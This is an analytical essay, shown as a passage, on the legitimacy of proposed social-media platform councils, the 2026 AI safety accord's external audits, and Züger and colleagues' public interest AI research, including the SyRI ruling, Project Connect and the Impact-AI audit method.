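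All members would receive equal pay, and temporary members would also get compensation for missing their normal work. Legal oversight would ensure a proper election. Membership could end with each parliamentary term, so the same people don't stay indefinitely.

The council's powers would go well beyond those of the Oversight Board. It could review the platform's terms of use, community standards and individual decisions on posts. It could also question or veto strategic decisions that affect citizens in its country. Users and non-users could bring complaints. The council would publish its decisions, with possible exceptions for privacy, and open its meetings to visitors at certain hours.

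Suppose a platform plans to change its recommendation algorithm to show more political posts just before a national election. The Oversight Board has no jurisdiction over the algorithm. The proposed council could ask the company to justify the change and, if the answer was unconvincing, block it in that country.

Iglesias Keller and Züger leave open how many seats the council would have, how they would be divided among the groups, what majority a veto would need and how the council would be funded. They also propose multistakeholderism, the inclusion of all interested groups, to strengthen input legitimacy. But Haggart and Iglesias Keller had earlier classed it mainly as a source of throughput legitimacy, because interest groups are not the citizenry. By that standard, the council gets most of its input legitimacy from its legal mandate and elected members, while the advocates mainly improve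 the process.

A council with a veto over platforms could become a tool of the government if political representatives held too many seats. Germany's broadcasting councils, which supervise public broadcasters on behalf of society, have faced this problem for decades. In *Platform://Democracy*, Bettina Hesse of the trade union ver.di recounts that the Federal Constitutional Court limited state representatives to a third of the seats in 2014. At the international broadcaster Deutsche Welle, state representatives still held 41 percent. A platform council would need a limit at least as strict as the court's.

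### Who gets heard

Rachel Griffin, a legal researcher at Sciences Po in Paris, doubts that councils would hear the people who most need them. In her essay for the same collection, she argues that "public values" often means the values of majorities and elites. A council that prizes legal expertise will tend to recruit from privileged groups. Even if everyone has the same formal right to complain, people with money, free time and education are better placed to use it. Individual complaints may also miss harms to a whole group, such as when moderation software wrongly deletes one minority's posts more often than other people's.

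The proposed council partly addresses this. Equal pay makes it easier for poorer people to serve, advocates for vulnerable groups have seats, and the council can examine general policies as well as single posts. But somebody still has to decide which groups count as vulnerable and who speaks for them. According to Griffin, such bodies largely exclude people such as sex workers and migrants. These groups would probably struggle to win an election too, because unpopular minorities attract few votes.

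Her doubts seem realistic given the makeup of the broadcasting councils. Hesse cites a study which found that their members were 57.8 years old on average, that more were men than women, and that poor people, disabled people and religious minorities were underrepresented. Members are volunteers with expense allowances, and some attend up to 34 meetings a year, which helps to explain why many are retired. Paying members would make it easier for working people to take part. Hesse also suggests choosing some members by lot, which would give people without an organisation behind them a better chance of joining. Iglesias Keller and Züger do not include this in their proposal.

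Griffin goes further in *Public and Private Power in Social Media Governance*. She expects schemes that rely on consultation and civil society to make unequal participation worse, and would rather change the market itself, with legal limits on surveillance advertising, less concentration and more non-commercial platforms. A council with a legal mandate and a veto is stronger than the schemes she criticises, but would still leave platforms' ownership and business model largely unchanged. Iglesias Keller and Züger themselves don't expect councils to correct every democratic failing of social media.

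### Size and access to information

A council that includes all these groups could become large. Kettemann and Schulz state in their summary that larger councils make decisions less effectively, though they may be more legitimate. They give no measurements of council size or effectiveness to support this, and they acknowledge that there is "limited evidence" on how best to build a council. In *Good advice*, Berger, Freihse and colleagues (2023) present nearly the same sentence as a hypothesis for discussion at an expert workshop.

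The trade-off is plausible, since more people usually take longer to agree. German broadcasting councils have between 26 and 74 members, and Hesse thinks the size of some may weaken individual responsibility. She proposes doing more of the work in small committees, which would let a council keep a broad membership.

Lack of information may be a bigger danger than size. In 2022 journalists from a commercial news outlet, not the supervisory bodies, uncovered alleged corruption at the Berlin-Brandenburg broadcaster RBB. The supervisors had relied on incomplete documents from the management they were supposed to oversee. The experts at the workshop that Berger and colleagues describe also insisted that a platform council needs access to company data. Iglesias Keller and Züger give their council a veto but no explicit right to such data. Without access, members might not learn about a harmful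 change to an algorithm in time to stop it.

### What a council should protect

In *What is Social Media's Place in Democracy?*, Patberg (2025) objects that proposals for reforming social media generally "put the cart before the horse", because reformers first have to decide what social media should contribute to democracy. Platforms could inform citizens, host careful debate, help activists to organise, or show politicians what people want, and these aims may require different rules. Patberg doesn't discuss councils, but the objection applies to them. For instance, a real-name rule might make debate more civil but expose dissidents. A council deciding whether to veto the rule would need some idea of whether civil debate or protecting dissidents matters more.

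Iglesias Keller and Züger could reply that citizens should decide the purpose of social media themselves, and that a council gives them a place to do it. This fits Züger's view that the public interest depends on the case and that people have to work it out together. The reply is partly convincing, because a theorist has no more authority than a company to choose that purpose for everyone else.

Patberg's own answer is a greater problem for the design. He follows Jürgen Habermas in distinguishing the centre of the political system, where institutions make binding decisions, from civil society at its periphery, and argues that reform should above all help citizens to challenge the centre. He doubts that governments would willingly design platforms on which people can challenge them effectively. The same doubt applies to a council that includes government nominees. If those nominees could help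 to veto a feature that protesters rely on, the council might weaken the citizens it was meant to serve. Iglesias Keller and Züger could avoid this by reserving the veto for the elected citizens and advocates.

### Councils in 2026

In *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a British local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees. In October 2026, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) issued a statement on Meta's handling of Brazil's elections and of an Instagram account called "No Kings", the name of a protest movement against President Trump. Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal of content, according to *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026). The Board can criticise Meta in public, but such statements do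 not bind the company.

Members of the European Parliament proposed an advisory European Social Media Council during negotiations over the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, but the Parliament left it out of its final position. The Act instead provides for independent bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms. National regulators certify these bodies for five years and can withdraw the certificate. Chu considers them more legitimate than the Oversight Board, partly because an elected legislature created the system. However, the bodies rule only on individual disputes, and their decisions are not binding and do not have to be published.

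Germany came closer in 2023, when a draft law provided for a council set up by parliament. The council would advise the national regulator but have no veto over what platforms do. None of these bodies gives elected citizens power over a platform's strategy, so Iglesias Keller and Züger's design has not yet been tested in practice.

### An application to AI auditors

One can also apply the three kinds of legitimacy to AI companies, though the application here is the present author's, not Züger's. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed on safety commitments with President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as self-regulation built around independent audits and internal controls. Reuters reported in December that the companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December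 2026 (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, The Jerusalem Post).

The accord has little input legitimacy. Voters elected the president, but he negotiated the accord with company heads, and the public has no way to change its terms. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls it nonbinding.

The accord could contribute most to throughput legitimacy, since an outside auditor may notice what a company's own staff overlook or prefer to ignore. But the companies hire the auditors, much as Meta pays for its Oversight Board. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) also points out that the accord has no penalties. Output legitimacy will depend on whether the audits lead companies to fix dangerous systems, which nobody can know until the auditors start.

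Better audits would improve the process, but citizens would gain more say only if a legislature made the audits compulsory, let a public body choose the auditors, and gave a council with elected members the right to read the auditors' findings and contest the company's response.

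## What case studies, project surveys and audits show

Züger and Asghari's theory implies that AI projects serve people better when they meet its criteria. Since 2022, Züger and colleagues have gathered evidence through case studies, studies of people who run such projects, lists of projects and an audit method. None of this work compares projects that met the criteria with similar projects that did not, so the prediction is untested. The evidence shows how the criteria work on real systems and that a project's description of itself reveals little.

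### SyRI and the Dutch court

SyRI, short for "System Risk Indicator", combined data from many public sources to find possible welfare and tax fraud. The Dutch Ministry of Social Affairs ran it from 2014 to 2019, mainly in poor neighbourhoods. Several NGOs sued, and in February 2020 the Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life.

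Züger and Asghari fault SyRI on all five of their original criteria. Nobody in court disputed that catching fraud is in the public interest, but Züger and Asghari write that SyRI failed to catch it, so it invaded people's privacy for no benefit. It undermined equality by targeting poor areas. Both houses of parliament had passed the law after a short discussion, but the ministry consulted no citizens or civil society groups about the design. The Dutch data protection authority had raised serious privacy concerns. The ministry kept most technical details secret, arguing that fraudsters could use them to game the system.

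Züger and Asghari go further than the judgment on two points. The court found only a risk of discrimination, while they write that it found the targeting discriminatory. It noted that the state had used SyRI solely in "problem districts", which need not be unlawful in itself, but that the system might link people to fraud because of a low income or a migration background. Without access to the risk model, the judges could not tell whether the safeguards removed that risk. They ruled against the state mainly because nobody could verify how SyRI worked. Its success rate did not decide the case, although Züger and Asghari write that a key problem for the judges was that SyRI didn't work. Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty, is a better source for the claim that SyRI failed to detect fraud, and Züger and Asghari also cite his brief to the court.

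The judgment is therefore weak evidence that SyRI discriminated or was useless. It is strong evidence that such systems need to be open to validation, because even a court hearing a lawsuit about SyRI could not check it for bias. The case also suggests that a parliamentary vote, which gives a system some input legitimacy, is not enough if nobody can examine the system afterwards.

Züger and Asghari believe that SyRI would have ended differently if the ministry had followed their approach, though they call this a hypothesis for further research. Researchers and civil society groups might have persuaded the ministry to redesign the system or drop it earlier, but the ministry might also have listened to them and changed nothing. Testing the hypothesis would require a similar system whose developers did involve the public.

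### Project Connect

Their second case is Project Connect, which UNICEF set up to map the world's schools and their internet connections. Official records in many countries are incomplete, so the project uses image recognition software to search satellite pictures for buildings that look like schools. Experienced mappers check the results, and separate tools measure internet connections. When Züger and Asghari wrote, the project had added the accurate locations of 23,100 schools in eight countries, including Kenya, Honduras and Kazakhstan. It was already part of Giga, a wider UNICEF initiative.

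Züger and Asghari consider the project a positive example. The team justifies it by the UN goals on education, inequality and poverty, and mapping so much land by other means would take more resources. The project has rules for protecting children's data. Outsiders can inspect its open-source tool, open dataset and peer-reviewed paper, and the team answered the researchers' questions immediately.

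The project does less well on deliberation. It works with education ministries, network operators and technology companies, which Züger and Asghari accept as co-design "in some sense", but they found it hard to tell whether affected citizens could take part meaningfully. This is awkward for their theory, because they regard deliberation as the only way to identify the public interest, and the project they call a success does not clearly meet that criterion. Either a project can serve the public without much public deliberation, or they were too quick to call this one a success.

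A school on the map may still have no internet connection, so the number of schools mapped isn't enough to judge the project. That would require knowing how many schools got a connection because of the map and whether their pupils benefited. Züger and Asghari also chose one apparent failure and one apparent success. These cases illustrate the criteria well, but two chosen cases can't show that the criteria generally separate good projects from bad ones.

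### What people who run projects can tell

Züger's research group also studied practitioners. In 2022 she and five co-authors wrote a report for Civic Coding, a network that three German federal ministries founded to promote AI for the common good. A joint 2023 article, *Handling the hype*, examined what the excitement about AI means for public-interest technology projects. Practitioners can explain obstacles that would never appear on a project's website, such as a grant that ends too early, but they are less reliable on whether their own project helps anyone.

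Züger's final report, *Abschlussbericht "Public Interest AI"*, recounts that her group's planned cooperation with Wheelmap, a map of wheelchair-accessible places, fell through after a change of staff. Work with new partners could not begin until June 2024, and the grant ended that September. The funder refused an extension, and the group gave up almost 60,000 euros that it had set aside for partners outside academia. Züger concedes that the group could have worked more intensively with partners to evaluate and develop its two tools, the text simplifier Simba and Claimspotting, which helps fact checkers find possible disinformation on Telegram.

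These researchers had written the criteria themselves, but a deadline and a refused extension still led them to cut back the outside checking that the theory requires. One group's experience can't show how common this is, but it makes it more plausible that funding rules matter as much as good intentions.

### Lists of projects

The group also published a questionnaire on its website, which 34 projects from different countries completed. It shared a dataset of public interest AI projects on Hugging Face, a platform for models and data. Such collections help researchers find cases, but teams that are proud of their project's openness are probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, so the answers may make the field look more open than it is.

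In July 2026 Sadiem Youssef, Züger and Lena Winter released a larger collection of 98 projects that claim to use AI for democracy. They explain their selection in HIIG's *Can AI strengthen democracy?* (2026). They started from the older dataset and added projects from two initiatives connected with the 2025 AI summit in Paris. One of these, the Paris Peace Forum, had picked 50 projects from 770 applications, and the team judged 24 of them to be related to democracy. The team found others through professional contacts and web searches for phrases such as "AI for democracy".

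A project qualified only if its online documentation explicitly claimed that it served democracy. The team looked at every project's website and recorded, where possible, who owns and funds the project, where it operates and whether it seeks a profit. They also noted whether the project seemed active and made a best guess at the technology it uses.

A project's inclusion therefore shows only that somebody claimed it helps democracy. Youssef, Züger and Winter say this clearly and neither confirm nor deny any of these claims. Some claims are never tested. Members of the Zenú Indigenous community in Colombia created an AI avatar called Gaitana for the parliamentary elections of March 2026. Two human candidates promised to leave their decisions as legislators to the platform, which would gather opinions from the community and build consensus. Neither won a seat, so nobody knows how well this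 would have worked.

The collection isn't representative either, so one cannot use it to calculate what share of such projects uses a certain method. HIIG reports that many of the 98 rely on language processing, for example to summarise discussions or detect misinformation. This is plausible for a field that consists largely of talking and writing, but it may partly reflect where the team looked. The team also noticed that AI projects tend to wind down once their funding ends, although it is often unclear from a website whether a project is still running. They suggest that researchers revisit the projects after a year, which would be worthwhile because survival is one of the few things outsiders can measure.

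### How the Impact-AI method works

Learning more about a project requires questioning the people behind it. *Impact Matters!* (Züger, State and Winter, 2026) describes an audit that does this, the Impact-AI method, in which auditors from outside the project examine an AI system already in use. The method combines the public interest with sustainability because, as the political scientist Helmut Weidner argued in 2002, neither is possible without the other. Public interest arguments tend to concern one community at a particular time, while sustainability also takes in future generations and the rest of the world. For instance, an AI service might suit a city's residents well but depend on badly paid data workers abroad.

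The audit begins only if the project's owners agree. The auditors read what is publicly available and ask for documents on funding, earlier audits, the model and the data. They also talk to independent experts in the project's field, such as education or journalism, and then adapt their questions to the case.

The auditors conduct at least four interviews, for which the method provides 218 questions on 68 topics. The first two are with the project's organisational lead. The first covers the project's goals, who made the important decisions and why the team chose AI over other solutions. The second covers the project's social, environmental and economic effects, including accessibility, complaints, possible harms and funding. A technical lead then answers questions about the model and its data in the third interview, and about privacy, security, energy use and hardware in the fourth. If necessary,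 the auditors also interview users or other people the system affects.

In the first interview, the auditors ask about the project's theory of change, which explains how its work should lead to the intended result. They distinguish outputs, which a project produces, from outcomes, which it is meant to bring about. Project Connect's map would be an output and better-connected schools an outcome. The auditors ask how well the project has achieved its outcomes and what role the AI played.

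After the interviews, the auditors sort passages from the transcripts and documents under 32 assessment criteria, and add new categories if something important doesn't fit. For each criterion, they answer a question on a five-step scale from green to red. The six groups of criteria cover governance, transparency and participation, the model and data, and social, environmental and economic sustainability. The auditors present the criteria to the public in a matrix. The owners can use the result to improve their project, and others can use it to argue about whether the project deserves support.

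### Rating participation

The eleventh criterion concerns stakeholders and co-design. If the auditors examined the traffic-planning software from Züger and Asghari's example, they would ask the organisational lead whom the team regards as stakeholders, which groups it consulted, and how much their views changed the project, including an example of such a change. They could then ask who is especially vulnerable to the system's effects, how often the team will repeat the consultation, and what it would have done with more time or money.

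The lead might answer that the team held two workshops with cyclists and bus passengers before the launch, and added bus delays to the model because passengers asked for it. The auditors compare the answer with the project's documents and may interview some passengers. They then have to judge whether there are "appropriate procedures" to include relevant stakeholders in the design, deployment and use of the system. The project did reasonably well on design, but the workshops stopped at the launch, so people who notice a problem later have no similar way to influence the software.

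For now, two careful auditors could reasonably disagree about which colour a mixed case like this one deserves. Züger and colleagues plan to write best-case and worst-case scenarios for the ratings so that auditors apply them more consistently.

The wording of the criterion is also a problem, because the interview questions cover how much influence participants had, but the rating question covers only procedures. A team engaged in participation washing could therefore still appear to have appropriate procedures. An alert auditor would notice this from the interview, but adding influence to the rating question would be safer.

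### The partners and the council

Züger's team developed the method over about eight months with the civil society organisations Greenpeace Germany and Economy for the Common Good (ECOnGOOD). Greenpeace contributes knowledge of environmental impacts, and ECOnGOOD already audits companies for their contribution to the common good. Züger told Döbereiner in *The image of AI as a tool is far too simple* that the partners also help to find projects and hold preliminary talks with them.

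A council of eleven experts advises the project for five years. According to HIIG's *Impact AI Project Council*, its members help improve the method and discuss how to interpret the results of 15 planned case studies. The project's own assessments thus include the deliberation that the theory requires. The members include Rumman Chowdhury, a data scientist; Sasha Luccioni, who studies AI's environmental impact; and Mophat Okinyi, a data trainer who campaigns for the rights of African tech workers.

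The council exposes the auditors' judgements to criticism from several fields, and Okinyi knows first-hand the kind of work that many AI systems depend on. But the project invited the council's members for their expertise, and by Züger's own theory such a group can't speak for the people a particular system affects. Interviews with those people therefore matter a lot, yet the method makes them optional. An audit could in principle rate how well a project serves the public after hearing only from its managers, its engineers and some outside experts.

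### The first cases

By spring 2026 the team had audited two projects by established NGOs, one against disinformation and one on how citizens form political opinions. Züger told Döbereiner that the next audit would be about digital administration. The first published case is Full Fact AI, a tool from the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact. HIIG's *Impact AI* describes it as software that monitors the media and picks out claims that may be worth checking, while humans decide whether the claims are true. The assessment covers the tool's strengths and possible improvements, and makes recommendations.

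The tool is a good test of the method because its benefits depend on what people do with it. It scores each claim by how likely it is to be worth a fact checker's time. Full Fact's *How AI can help fact checkers* gives the example of a misreported study on prostate cancer screening. The tool flagged the claim to a fact checker, who contacted the study's author, and a newspaper eventually published a correction.

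An auditor should look for this kind of connection between output and outcome. But this is a single success story, and it comes from Full Fact, which has used machine learning since 2016 and now sells licences for its tools, including this one. To judge the tool's effect, one would need to know how often fact checkers act on its suggestions and how many of the same claims they would have found anyway. Interviews can establish whether Full Fact has collected these figures, but cannot replace them.

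### What an audit leaves open

Züger and colleagues want their audits to make a project's procedures and effects visible enough for people to debate them. They don't award certificates or labels or check whether a project obeys the law, and they don't think any method can verify that a project is in the public interest. They also hope to add experiments on models and data, which would make the audits less dependent on what interviewees say, but this requires access that a project may be unable or unwilling to give.

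Comparing the cases will be difficult too. Züger and colleagues argue that audits of different projects remain comparable because most questions and all the criteria stay the same. But the method has since changed. HIIG now describes seven steps and 25 criteria and intends to refine the method with each case, so a rating from 2026 may not be comparable with one from 2029, when the Volkswagen Foundation's funding ends. The team could solve this by rating the early cases again with the final criteria.

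The fifteen cases will be a small and unusual group. HIIG invites applications from for-profit and non-profit projects that publicly claim to serve society or sustainability, are already in operation, and expect to run for at least another year. This excludes projects that have collapsed, and the people behind a weak project have little reason to apply. Good ratings would therefore be evidence about the projects that took part, but not about "AI for good" in general.

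Projects can also ignore the audits, even a red rating. Züger and colleagues acknowledge the complaint by Birhane and others that audits often remain an academic exercise without consequences. They reply that a larger set of cases could support more general demands for change, and they want to train other people to use the method. HIIG plans a fellowship for this in 2027, open to journalists, officials and company staff as well as researchers. But the big AI companies seem unlikely to ask for an audit. When Döbereiner asked whether they would be interested, Züger answered that the industry was, if anything, giving sustainability and the public interest less priority.

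A voluntary audit of SyRI would probably have failed. The ministry withheld technical details even from the opposition parties and the NGOs that sued it, so it is unlikely to have given them to researchers. To examine a system like that, auditors would need a legal right to see the documents.
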